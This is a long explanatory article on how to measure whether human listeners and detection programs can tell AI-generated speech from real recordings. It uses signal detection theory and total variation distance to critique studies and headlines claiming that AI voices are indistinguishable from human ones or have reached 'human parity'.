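# Measuring whether people and detectors can tell AI-generated speech from real speech

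## What it means to say that AI speech cannot be told from real speech

AI-generated speech is sound that a computer produces to pass for a person talking. In September 2025, Queen Mary University of London published an announcement titled *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. Researchers there asked people to judge human voices and two kinds of AI voice: clones, which imitate a particular person, and voices from a large voice model that imitate nobody in particular. They concluded that the clones can sound as real as human voices. The headline is broader than this finding because it covers AI voices in general, and it doesn't specify who is unable to tell them from human voices.

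The question matters because the technology that reads out directions in cars and speaks for people who have lost their voices can also be used for fraud. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a 2019 case in which fraudsters used it to steal $243,000 from a British energy company by imitating the chief executive of its parent company. People who study such fraud call a recording of a person speaking real or "bona fide" speech, and they call a machine's imitation fake speech, spoofed speech or an audio deepfake.

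### How machines produce speech

A standard text-to-speech (TTS) system first converts written text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. An acoustic model then predicts how much energy the sound should have at each frequency from moment to moment, and a vocoder turns that prediction into a waveform, the sequence of numbers that a loudspeaker plays.

Many newer systems use a language model for the middle step. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of them from Alibaba, a Chinese company. For one version, the designers first trained a program to compress speech into tokens, which are entries in a fixed catalogue of sound patterns. Each second of speech becomes 12.5 steps of 16 tokens each. In each step, one token mostly carries what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 add the detail of voice and delivery. The language model predicts speech tokens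 from text, much as a chatbot predicts words, and a small network turns the tokens into sound. The team trained the system on more than five million hours of speech. It needs three seconds of a person's voice to produce a voice clone, which is fake speech in that person's voice.

Voice conversion (VC) starts from speech instead of text, and changes the speaker's voice while keeping the words. The system in *RT-VC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits incoming speech into pitch, loudness, whether the vocal folds are vibrating, and estimated movements of the vocal tract. It shifts the pitch into the target speaker's range, adds a numerical summary of the target's voice, and rebuilds the sound from these parts. The delay is 61 milliseconds on a laptop processor, so a person could use it in a live conversation.

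Speech generation systems can leave traces in the audio. Vocoders tend to leave faint, systematic patterns in the waveform. Models trained to minimise average error drift towards an average voice and lose some of what distinguishes one speaker from another. Other traces are linguistic. In human speech, a consonant slightly changes the pitch of the vowel that follows it, because the larynx is tenser for some consonants than for others. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which TTS models reproduced this effect in common words but not in rare ones. A program can measure this difference, though a listener probably couldn't hear it.

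### From a recording to an answer

A detector (in the security literature, a countermeasure) is a program that takes in a recording and puts out a score for how likely the recording is to be real. Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, set out a classical way to compute it. The designers fit one statistical model to real speech and another to fake speech. The detector cuts a new recording into short frames, measures the acoustic properties of each, and compares how probable those measurements, X, are under the two models:

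score = log p(X | real) − log p(X | fake)

A score above zero means the recording fits the model of real speech better than the model of fake speech. Later detectors often replace the two models with a neural network that works on the waveform directly. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the report on the fifth round of a public competition in detecting fake speech, includes two such networks as baselines. Each takes four seconds of sound, represented as 64,000 numbers, and returns a single score.

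A score is not yet an answer. Somebody has to choose a threshold, above which the detector answers "real" and below which it answers "fake". Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, have in mind a bank that recognises its customers by voice. With a high threshold the bank keeps out more fakes and turns away more of its own customers. With a low one it spares the customers and lets in more fakes. Whatever the threshold, every answer falls into one of four boxes:

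| Recording | Answer | Outcome | Name in ASVspoof papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | "Fake" | Hit | (no error) |
| Fake | "Real" | Missed fake | False alarm |
| Real | "Fake" | False alarm | Miss |
| Real | "Real" | Correct acceptance | (no error) |

The hit rate is the share of fake recordings that the judge calls fake, and the missed-fake rate is the share that the judge calls real. The false alarm rate is the share of real recordings that the judge calls fake, and the rest are correct acceptances. The hit rate and the false alarm rate therefore determine the whole table for a given threshold. The table also applies to human listeners. A suspicious listener has something like a high threshold, and calls more recordings fake, both real and AI-generated.

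The last column is easy to misread because ASVspoof papers name the two errors the other way round. These detectors were first built for access control, where the aim is to find the genuine customer, so failing to recognise one is a "miss" and admitting an impostor is a "false alarm". A false alarm rate in an ASVspoof paper therefore measures how often a detector accepts fake speech, not how often it wrongly flags real speech. Kinnunen and colleagues remark, about a closely related error rate, that the choice of which class to treat as positive is arbitrary. Sahidullah and colleagues use clearer names, "false acceptance" for accepting fake speech and "false rejection" for rejecting real speech.

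### Five missing facts

Nobody can say what would refute the Queen Mary headline without knowing who judges, which real recordings and which fakes they compare, under what conditions they listen, and how much audio they get. Changing any of these can make an indistinguishable voice obviously fake, or the reverse.

Some listeners are better than others at telling AI speech from real speech. In a large game-based study that Sun and colleagues summarise, native speakers did better than non-native speakers and younger people did better than older ones, but experience in information technology gave no advantage. A result from one group of volunteers may therefore not hold for another, let alone for phoneticians or detection programs.

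The result of a comparison depends on the real recordings as well as the fake ones. Earlier ASVspoof rounds took their real speech from about 100 speakers in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb all echo. For the fifth round, the organisers used a collection of more than 4,000 speakers recorded on many kinds of equipment. Recording conditions matter because a judge may be able to tell real from fake without attending to the voice, for example if only the real speech has background noise. To remove some of these cues, Wang and colleagues put real and fake recordings through the same kinds of compression and cut the silence from the beginning and end of each recording in the evaluation set.

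The fake speech in that evaluation set comes from 16 kinds of attack. They range from MaryTTS, an older synthesiser, to systems that can clone a voice that wasn't in their training data, and some add filters that the organisers designed to mislead detectors. An average over all 16 can hide a single generator that fools everyone, which is all a forger needs. Conversely, a test of one excellent generator doesn't support a conclusion about AI speech in general.

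Listening conditions include the channel. A narrow-band telephone line samples the sound 8,000 times a second and so loses everything above 4,000 hertz, where consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy. According to Sun and colleagues, synthesis leaves distinctive artifacts in such consonants, among other places, so a phone call probably removes some of the evidence. It also matters whether listeners know that fakes may be present and whether they can talk back. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting AI-written text, contrasts the judge of a finished text with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the last answer. A listener can do the same on a live call but not with a voicemail.

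The amount of audio is the simplest of the five and perhaps the one most readily left out of headlines. Schnell points out that if a longer sample contains everything in a shorter one, the extra audio cannot make the best possible judge less accurate. It helps only if it contains new evidence, and real judges can tire or lose track. A finding about clips of a few seconds therefore does not establish how well people or detectors would do on a ten-minute call.

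### Listeners, today's detectors, and every possible judge

Of the five, the choice of judge causes the most confusion, because "indistinguishable" slides between three claims of very different strength.

Detectors may be able to tell AI speech from real speech even when listeners cannot, and a claim about today's detectors covers only the programs that exist now. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes a detector, quotes an academic leaderboard on which four commercial detectors had equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on recordings from ASVspoof 5. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed fakes are equally frequent.) These figures are only indicative, because the leaderboard does not document which part of the recordings it uses, and the recordings are not the clones that Queen Mary's listeners heard. They are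 still enough to show that listening tests cannot replace tests of detectors.

The strongest claim is that no possible judge can tell real speech from fake, whatever its hearing, training or computing power. The exact form of this claim compares two probability distributions, one for real recordings and one for fakes, each giving the odds of producing any given recording. Any yes-or-no property, such as an audible breath in the first two seconds, may be more common in one distribution than in the other. If 60% of real recordings have the breath and 40% of fakes do, the gap is 0.2. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap that any property can produce, including properties too complicated to put into words. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no recording could come from both.

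The link to accuracy takes only a little algebra. A judge with a fixed rule in effect marks out a set of recordings to call fake. The share of all fakes that fall inside the set is the hit rate, and the share of all real recordings that fall inside it is the false alarm rate. When real and fake are equally common,

accuracy = ½ × hit rate + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate) = ½ + ½ × (hit rate − false alarm rate)

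Belonging to the set is itself a yes-or-no property, so the difference in the last bracket can never exceed TV. A judge who always names the supply more likely to have yielded the recording reaches that limit. Hence

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

If the breath were the only difference between the AI speech and the real speech, the best possible judge would be right 60% of the time. "No possible judge can tell" means that the total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0 and the best accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

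AI speech can differ from real speech by too little for the difference to be useful. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.02, the best judge of a single recording is right 51% of the time, which is no use to a bank. But someone with a large batch of recordings, all from the same source, could still tell whether that source was AI or real. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026), which is also about text, cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, which here is a few thousand recordings.

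Since no judge can beat the limit, a judge's accuracy sets a minimum for TV. According to *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020), TV is at least the judge's accuracy on real recordings plus the accuracy on fakes, minus 1. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings therefore shows that TV is at least 0.85. In practice, one has to subtract a margin for sampling error, which the paper derives.

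A judge's failure to tell AI speech from real speech does not show that the two are indistinguishable. If the judge's hit rate equals the false alarm rate, the result shows only that the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of speech is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions. Someone who ignores the audio and flips a coin will score about 50% even on a crude robot voice. Garland points out that a classifier's poor accuracy is evidence of a small TV only if there is a separate reason to think the classifier is close to the best possible one. There is no such reason for human listeners when programs can pick out the fakes. A listening test can therefore support the claim that listeners cannot tell the difference, and it can refute the claim that nobody can, but it cannot establish that nobody can.

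Listeners who are consistently wrong about which speech is AI-generated still count as able to tell it from real speech. Some studies of AI-generated faces have found "hyperrealism", in which people judge the artificial faces to be human more often than the real ones. These people's hit rate is below their false alarm rate, so reversing all their answers would identify the artificial faces better than chance. Queen Mary University of London reports that its researchers looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it.

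Of the five missing facts, the formula removes only the identity of the judge. The other four affect the two distributions. Schnell stresses that neither human writing nor AI writing has a single distribution, and the same is true of speech, so TV changes with the speakers, the microphones, the generator and the length of the clips. Compressing real and fake recordings by passing them through the same phone line can lower TV but cannot raise it, because a judge with the original recordings could always run them through the line first and then judge them as someone who heard only the compressed versions would.

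A test can also reveal a difference between AI and real speech without asking listeners to spot fakes. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026) describes a study by two researchers at University College London and the University of Roehampton, in which listeners understood voice clones better than human voices in noise. If the clones and the human recordings had come from the same distribution, listeners would on average have understood the same share of words in both. By the inequality that Garland relies on, the gap between the two average shares is a lower bound on TV for those recordings, even if every listener believed the clones were people.

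## How to score a listening test

A listener who calls every recording real gets 100% of the real recordings right and 0% of the fakes. That listener scores 50% overall if half the recordings are fake and 90% if a tenth are, even while ignoring the audio. Percent correct therefore depends on the mix of recordings and on how readily the listener answers "fake", as well as on how well the listener can tell real speech from fake.

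Using equal numbers of real and fake recordings removes only part of the problem. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people who try to pick out faces they have already seen from a set that includes new ones. One gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new faces right. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, for an average of 74% correct. According to the theory, their memories are equally good despite their different scores, and the second person is just more willing to answer "old".

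### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how artificial it sounds. These impressions vary because some people sound stilted, some fakes sound natural, and the same clip can sound different to the same listener on a second hearing. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from real clips follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and those from fakes follow a second curve of the same width, shifted towards "artificial". The listener answers "fake" whenever an impression exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations.

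Nobody can observe the impressions, but the hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough to work out d′. Put the peak for real clips at 0, the peak for fakes at d′ and the threshold at k. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve: z(p) is how many standard deviations from the mean you have to go for a share p of the curve to lie below you. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The false alarm rate is the share of real clips above the threshold, which makes z(false alarm rate) equal to −k. The hit rate is the share of fakes above it, which makes z(hit rate) equal to d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

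d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two peaks. That distance is k − d′/2, or

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c means the listener leans towards "real", and a negative c means they lean towards "fake". Both people in Wixted's example have a d′ of about 2, but the first has a c of 0 and the second a c of about −1.

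The listener who calls everything real has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ can't be calculated. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of clips of each kind. With 40 real clips and 40 fakes, both rates become 0.5/41. This listener's d′ is then 0 and c is about 2.25, which fits someone who can't tell the difference and always answers "real".

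Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that d′ is unaffected by response bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and two possible answers don't provide enough data to check this. The assumption looks doubtful for a test that mixes several speech generators, since the fakes may then vary more than the real clips. A small difference in d′ between two studies may therefore mean little if one study's listeners were more inclined to answer "fake".

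### One clip or two

In some tests, listeners hear a real clip and a fake one and say which is fake. They pick the clip that sounds more artificial, so they don't need a threshold for calling a clip fake. This measures sensitivity more cleanly, but the same d′ gives a higher score than in a test where listeners judge one clip at a time.

To see why, let Φ be the inverse of z, which turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. An unbiased listener who hears one clip at a time has a threshold halfway between the peaks, d′/2 from each, and is right with probability Φ(d′/2). A listener who hears a pair is right whenever the fake seems more artificial than the real clip. The difference between the two independent impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the listener is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). When d′ is 1, listeners are right 69% of the time with single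 clips and 76% with pairs.

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, ran both kinds of test with the same recordings and different listeners, 529 people in all. Those who heard single clips caught 73.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 32.2% of the real clips. That gives a d′ of about 1.07, which predicts a score of about 78% on pairs, but the actual score was 86%. One likely reason is that both clips in a pair contained the same sentence, so anything odd about the sentence affected both impressions and cancelled out, whereas the formula assumes the two impressions are independent. Another likely reason is that pooling answers from listeners with different thresholds tends to lower the d′ calculated from single clips.

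Mai and colleagues call the paired test unrealistic, because someone who encounters a fake is unlikely to have a real recording of the same words for comparison. The test's 86% result is therefore a poor guide to how well people would detect fake speech on the phone.

### The study behind the headline

The announcement from Queen Mary University of London is based on a paper by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025). *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports three experiments, each with 50 listeners who were native English speakers living in the UK. All three used the same recordings of 40 human voices. Experiment 1a mixed these with 40 generic AI voices, which the researchers made with ElevenLabs software by specifying an age, a gender and an accent. Experiment 1b replaced the generic voices with clones of the 40 speakers, each based on about four minutes of recordings.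 Experiment 2 used all 120 voices.

Each voice had one clip, a reading of one of four sentences from a standard passage about rainbows. A clone and its original never had the same sentence. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), listening tests nearly always use short sentences like these, played in isolation, and most often ask listeners to rate naturalness and similarity to the target speaker rather than judge whether the speech is real or fake.

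The researchers regenerated AI clips that had audible glitches, reasoning that a forger would also discard bad output. They also removed background noise, silences and breaths from all the clips, real and fake, and evened out the loudness, because they thought it would be unfair to clean up only the AI voices. This made the real clips less like ordinary speech, so the results apply to polished sentences and may not carry over to recordings such as voicemail.

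In experiments 1a and 1b, listeners first rated how trustworthy and how dominant each voice sounded, without knowing that any were artificial. The researchers then told them that some were, and asked them to rate how real each voice sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. Finally, the listeners decided whether each clip was human or AI-generated. By then they had rated every clip three times, which is more exposure than the target of a scam gets.

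| Experiment | AI voices | AI clips judged human | Real clips judged human | d′ from these rates | d′ in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Generic | 41% | 81% | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| 1b | Clones | 58% | 62% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Generic | 39% | 72% | 0.86 | 2.93 |
| 2 | Clones | 70% | 72% | 0.06 | 0.13 |

In experiment 1b, listeners called 42% of the clones AI-generated (the hit rate) and 38% of the real voices AI-generated (the false alarm rate). Since z(42%) is −0.20 and z(38%) is −0.31, d′ is 0.10 and c is 0.25. These listeners were right 52% of the time and leaned towards answering "real".

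The last two columns differ partly because Lavan and colleagues calculated d′ for each listener and then took the average. But averaging can't explain the 2.93. An unbiased listener with that d′ would be right 93% of the time, while the rates in that row give about 67% correct. The 2.93 is probably a mistake, and 0.86 is the safer figure. Lavan and colleagues also count a real voice judged human as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

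The recordings of real people were the same in every experiment, but listeners judged 81% of them human when the other clips were generic AI voices, 62% when the others were clones, and 72% when the others were a mix of both. Lavan and colleagues suggest that obviously artificial voices make the real ones sound more human, and that convincing clones make listeners doubt their own judgment. A false alarm rate therefore applies only to the set of clips that produced it. Comparing the 41% of generic voices judged human with the 62% of real voices judged human in the clone experiment would give a d′ of 0.53, about half the correct figure.

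### How well the headlines fit

The university's headline is wrong about AI voices in general, because listeners told the generic ones from real voices fairly well, but it is nearly right about clones. In experiment 1b, listeners' d′ for clones was not significantly above 0 (p = .100), and the paper concludes that they had no sensitivity to the difference between clones and real voices. In experiment 2, it was significantly above 0 (p = .018). The two results are similar, since the means and standard deviations in the paper imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.02 to 0.22 and 0.03 to 0.23. Listeners could probably tell clones from real voices, but only barely.

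An average can also hide differences between listeners. If all 50 people in experiment 1b had had the same true sensitivity, their individual d′ values would have had a standard deviation of roughly 0.28 by chance alone, but the actual figure was 0.41. Some listeners were probably better than the average suggests, and others may have relied on cues that misled them.

Listeners in experiment 1b also rated the clones as more dominant than the real voices, with averages of 49.4 and 44.0 out of 100, a statistically significant gap. They evidently heard a difference but did not recognise it as a sign of AI. As with the tests of intelligibility in noise, the gap between the averages gives a lower limit on the total variation distance. That limit is about 0.05, before allowing for sampling error, compared with 0.04 from the human-or-AI answers.

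Bryce's Euronews article, *Most people can't tell the difference between AI and human voices*, gives the 58% and the 62% correctly in the text, but a photo caption states that 58% of participants mistook the clones for real. The 58% is a share of judgments, and the study did not classify participants as fooled or not fooled. The article also describes listeners as unable to distinguish clones from the voices behind them, which suggests a side-by-side comparison, but the listeners heard one clip at a time.

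Lavan and colleagues expected that the clones might show hyperrealism, which in signal detection terms would be a negative d′. They found no hyperrealism on average in any of the experiments. Some individual clones were rated more real than their originals, but each of those comparisons uses only one short clip per voice.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time. Lavan and colleagues report that the same listeners judged 67% of the real voices human. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.69, which is still poor but several times the figure for the Queen Mary clones, so it is not yet settled that people can't tell cloned voices from real ones.

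### What a hundred clips would add

A d′ of 0.10 is almost useless for judging one clip, but small differences add up. Suppose a listener hears n clips, knows that they are either all real or all fake, and adds up the impressions. If the clips are independent, the gap between the expected totals for real and fake is n × d′. The standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √n, because random variations partly cancel. Dividing one by the other gives

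d′ for n clips = √n × d′ for one clip

Over 100 clips, a d′ of 0.10 grows to 1.0, and an unbiased listener would be right about 69% of the time. Getting to 90% would take about 660 clips. The 1/TV² result that Garland cites scales the same way.

Listeners would have to remember how artificial each clip sounded, which is difficult. If they instead made 100 separate "real" or "fake" decisions and went with the more common answer, they would be right about 65% of the time, because each decision discards how strong the impression was.

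The larger problem is that clips from one source are not independent. They share a speaker, a microphone and a room, or else a generator. A man with a flat voice who sounds artificial in one recording will probably sound artificial in the next, and the hundredth recording will mostly repeat the same misleading evidence. If the impressions from any two clips of one source have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

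d′ for n clips = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 clips raise d′ from 0.10 to 0.30 instead of 1.0, and the listener is right 56% of the time. Adding more clips barely helps, because d′ cannot exceed 0.10/√0.1, or about 0.32. Adding speakers would help if the question is whether a whole collection of recordings is fake, but a listener judging whether one particular caller is real can only listen to one speaker.

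Work on AI-generated text has reached similar conclusions. Schnell notes that even the best possible detector's error need not approach zero as the text gets longer. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a more optimistic theorem, in which detection remains possible however small the difference between the distributions of human and AI text, even if some samples depend on each other. But the theorem assumes that the samples fall into independent groups, and a hundred clips of one voice are closer to one group than to a hundred.

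### Checking a published result

The formulas also help check whether a study's figures are consistent. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognise AI voices in scam calls. They wrote four short scripts, about bank fraud, taxes, a lottery and a game-show prize, with the same "uh"s and "um"s for human and AI speakers. The clips, from two men and two generic AI voices, lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and some were calm and some urgent. Twenty-two listeners in the United States judged 8 real clips and 8 fakes.

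The paper reports that listeners were right 37.5% of the time, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing, and that their d′ was about zero. In a test with two possible answers and equal numbers of real and fake clips, these results would contradict each other, because an accuracy of 37.5% would put the hit rate 25 percentage points below the false alarm rate and make d′ negative. For unbiased listeners, the rates would be 37.5% and 62.5%, and d′ would be −0.64. This would be a remarkable finding of hyperrealism.

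Listeners could answer "human", "AI" or "Uncertain", and Bhatti and colleagues counted "Uncertain" as wrong when they calculated accuracy. The clip-by-clip percentages in the paper imply that between 41 and 73 of the 352 answers were "Uncertain". People who chose it that often and guessed the rest of the time would score 40% to 44%, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. When listeners chose "human" or "AI", they were correct between 42% and 47% of the time. These results don't support the paper's statement that listeners did reliably worse than random guessing.

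Its d′ is harder to check because Bhatti and colleagues averaged over listeners and gave no exact value. If "Uncertain" counts as not calling a clip AI, the published percentages are consistent with a d′ between about −0.6 and 0.1 for all listeners combined. The value could therefore be "approximately zero" or clearly negative.

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to report "uncertain" answers separately and count them as neither "human" nor "AI" when calculating d′. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes a study that did this with "Not sure" answers about whether people's teammates were AI. Doing the same for the scam calls would give a combined d′ between about −0.4 and −0.2. Stanislaw and Todorov's treatment of rating scales suggests treating "uncertain" as a middle rating instead. The researcher calculates one pair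 of rates with "uncertain" counted as "human" and another with it counted as "AI", which keeps every answer in the analysis.

Even with perfect scoring, the study had too few clips and listeners to distinguish a d′ of zero from the 0.10 for the Queen Mary clones. When a listener hears only eight clips of each kind, chance alone gives that listener's d′ a standard error of about 0.6. Averaging over 22 listeners still leaves a 95% margin of roughly ±0.26.

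That margin covers variation among similar listeners but not among voices, and the test had only two human speakers. Listeners answered "AI" at least as often as "human" for each of the first man's four clips. They said they took monotone or overly smooth delivery as a sign of AI, so his manner of speaking may explain many of the false alarms. If Bhatti and colleagues had hired a livelier speaker, the same 22 people might have seemed considerably better at recognising AI.

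## Testing the claim that synthetic speech has reached human parity

Developers of speech systems usually ask listeners how good a voice sounds, not whether it belongs to a person. If synthetic speech scores as well as real recordings, the developers may claim "human parity". Most of these scores come from three kinds of test.

In a mean opinion score (MOS) test, listeners grade each clip on its own from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"), usually for naturalness. A tie means synthetic and real clips got the same average grade, which needn't be high. In *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025), 200 listeners assessed 20 text-to-speech systems alongside real recordings, and the real recordings averaged only 3.70.

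A comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) is an average of listeners' ratings. Listeners hear a synthetic clip and a real one, then rate how much better or worse the synthetic one is, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). An average of 0 is a tie. It can mean that nobody heard a difference, or that half the listeners answered +2 and the other half −2, in which case everyone heard a difference but disagreed about which voice was better.

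MUSHRA stands for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". Listeners hear several versions of the same sentence side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. One version is an unlabelled human recording (the hidden reference), and another is usually a deliberately degraded clip (the anchor), which gives listeners an example of poor quality. A system ties with human speech when its average rating equals that of the hidden reference.

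### Why a good rating is not proof of parity

If synthetic and real speech were indistinguishable, listeners would on average give them equal ratings on any question. But equal ratings don't prove that the two are indistinguishable, because someone can recognise a station announcement as artificial and still give it 4 out of 5 for being clear and pleasant. A score above human speech is even weaker evidence of parity, since listeners who reliably prefer the synthetic clips must be hearing some difference.

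The wording of the question also affects the results. In the first study in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), 229 listeners chose which of two agents sounded more like a real person, and another 226 chose which they would prefer to talk to. As the title indicates, the results differed between the two questions.

A well-known claim of parity shows how little evidence can lie behind such scores. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that a Microsoft system was the first to reach human parity in cloning voices from a short sample. They defined parity as beating real recordings on three measures: how accurately a speech recogniser transcribed the words, listeners' comparative ratings of naturalness (CMOS), and listeners' ratings of how much the voice resembled the speaker's.

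On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, the system's CMOS was +0.033, or one extra point in every thirty comparisons. The test had 20 listeners and 40 sentences, and the paper gives no margin of error for this score. If every listener judged every sentence, and the 800 ratings were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin would be about ±0.07, twice the advantage.

The other scores are hard to take at face value. Listeners rated the clones' resemblance to the speaker at 4.61 out of 5, but gave the speaker's own recordings only 4.13. This is probably because a clone copies the delivery and sound quality of the sample, while a second recording of the same person may differ in both. On another collection, VCTK, even the older VALL-E had a positive CMOS, so it would already have reached human parity if judged on naturalness alone.

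Of the 20 systems that Minixhofer and colleagues tested, three had previously been reported to score within 0.05 of real speech, and four to score above it. In the retest, which used audiobooks, YouTube videos and children's speech, all 20 had a lower MOS than the real recordings. One system, Vevo, had a CMOS of +0.08, but the margin of ±0.18 was too wide to establish that it matched real speech to within 0.05.

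### The Human Fooling Rate

Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, asked the more direct question. They played listeners one clip at a time and had them answer "human" or "machine". The Human Fooling Rate (HFR) is the percentage of answers to synthetic clips that are "human":

HFR = 100 × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[yᵢⱼ = human] / (N × T)

N is the number of listeners, T is the number of clips each one hears, and yᵢⱼ is listener i's answer to clip j. The bracketed term is 1 if the answer is "human" and 0 if it is "machine". HFR is the same as the missed-fake rate, so it means little without the share of real recordings that the same listeners call human.

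The researchers recruited 135 native speakers of American English and collected more than 30,300 ratings across all tests. They told listeners to wear headphones, play each clip to the end, and listen for signs such as a robotic voice, odd pauses and flat delivery. These instructions probably made listeners more suspicious of both real and fake speech than someone answering the phone would be.

The first three sets of recordings in the table are of people reading aloud. The fourth, Expresso, contains expressive conversational speech by professional voice actors. The researchers used two of the actors' voices. The last column gives MUSHRA ratings for the Expresso clips.

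| Voice | LJSpeech, judged human | LibriTTS, judged human | LibriSpeech, judged human | Expresso, judged human | Expresso, MUSHRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 78.3% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 74.8 |
| PlayHT (commercial) | – | – | – | 71.5% | 85.4 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | – | – | – | 69.9% | 80.4 |
| F5-TTS | 49.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 50.3% | 70.8 |
| StyleTTS2 | 61.3% | 45.7% | 45.7% | 38.6% | 71.2 |
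| XTTS | 59.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 41.8% | 76.6 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 41.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% | 44.6% | 68.2 |
| VoiceCraft | 37.3% | 28.3% | 31.0% | 30.5% | 49.0 |

StyleTTS2's developers claimed a CMOS of +0.28 on LJSpeech, which would put it above human speech. In the fooling test, listeners called 61% of its clips human, compared with 78% of the real ones, even though the system had been trained on LJSpeech. It clearly failed to match real speech, but that doesn't mean the fakes were obvious. With equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, these rates give an accuracy of 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

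In one study, XTTS's MUSHRA quality rating on Expresso was 1.8 points higher than that of the real recordings, but listeners called only 42% of its clips human, against 71% of the real ones. Varadhan and colleagues suggest that MUSHRA listeners reward similarity to the reference and overlook small artifacts that reveal a clip is synthetic. In a follow-up, they asked 15 listeners why they answered "machine". The most common complaint about the open-source systems was a "digital" voice quality, which listeners reported for 36% of open-source clips, 9% of commercial clips and 7% of real clips.

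The two commercial systems, PlayHT and ElevenLabs, were within a percentage point of the real recordings on the fooling test. But PlayHT's MUSHRA rating was more than 10 points higher than the real actors' rating. Although the paper gives no margins of error for these ratings, a gap that large would be surprising if the clips were indistinguishable. Listeners may have heard a difference without taking it as a sign that the speech was synthetic, much as the Queen Mary listeners found clones more dominant than real voices.

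The researchers also trained two open-source systems further on 40 hours of Expresso recordings. VoiceCraft's fooling rate rose from 31% to 43% and F5-TTS's from 50% to 52%, but both remained well short of the real actors.

### Why dull recordings are easy to match

A system that can speak only in a newsreader's monotone will be rated as equal to a recording of a monotonous newsreader. The system may be unable to laugh, hesitate or stress the right word, but the comparison won't reveal this if the person in the recording doesn't do these things either. Voice-cloning systems also copy the delivery of the sample they are given, so a flat sample tends to produce a flat clone. Varadhan and colleagues argue that standard datasets of people reading aloud therefore make progress look greater than it is, especially in CMOS and MUSHRA tests.

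Some of the results fit this. StyleTTS2's fooling rate fell from 61% on LJSpeech to 39% on Expresso, and XTTS's fell from 59% to 42%. However, F5-TTS and GPT-SoVITS did slightly better on Expresso, and two of the systems may have scored lower there for other reasons. StyleTTS2, for example, was not trained on those voices.

Varadhan and colleagues propose choosing collections whose real recordings have a high fooling rate. By that standard, Expresso is no better than LibriSpeech, since listeners judged 71% of the real clips to be human in both, and LJSpeech is better than either. Expresso's rate may be low because its test included the convincing commercial clones. Listeners in the Queen Mary experiments likewise trusted the same real voices less when the fakes were better. The rate for real speech is therefore a poor measure of how expressive the recordings are. Choosing recordings by their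 content, such as emotional speech or spontaneous conversation, may be better.

### Failing to find a difference is not finding equality

A test with too few ratings can make synthetic speech seem to match human speech when it doesn't. On Expresso, F5-TTS's fooling rate was 20 points below the rate for real speech. If each rate had come from only 30 ratings, that gap would not have been statistically significant, and a careless researcher could have reported "no significant difference from human speech". An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it.

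*Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a paper about saving computation in speech synthesis, reports that its author compared clips informally and heard several pairs as the "same", but adds that this is not the result of an equivalence test.

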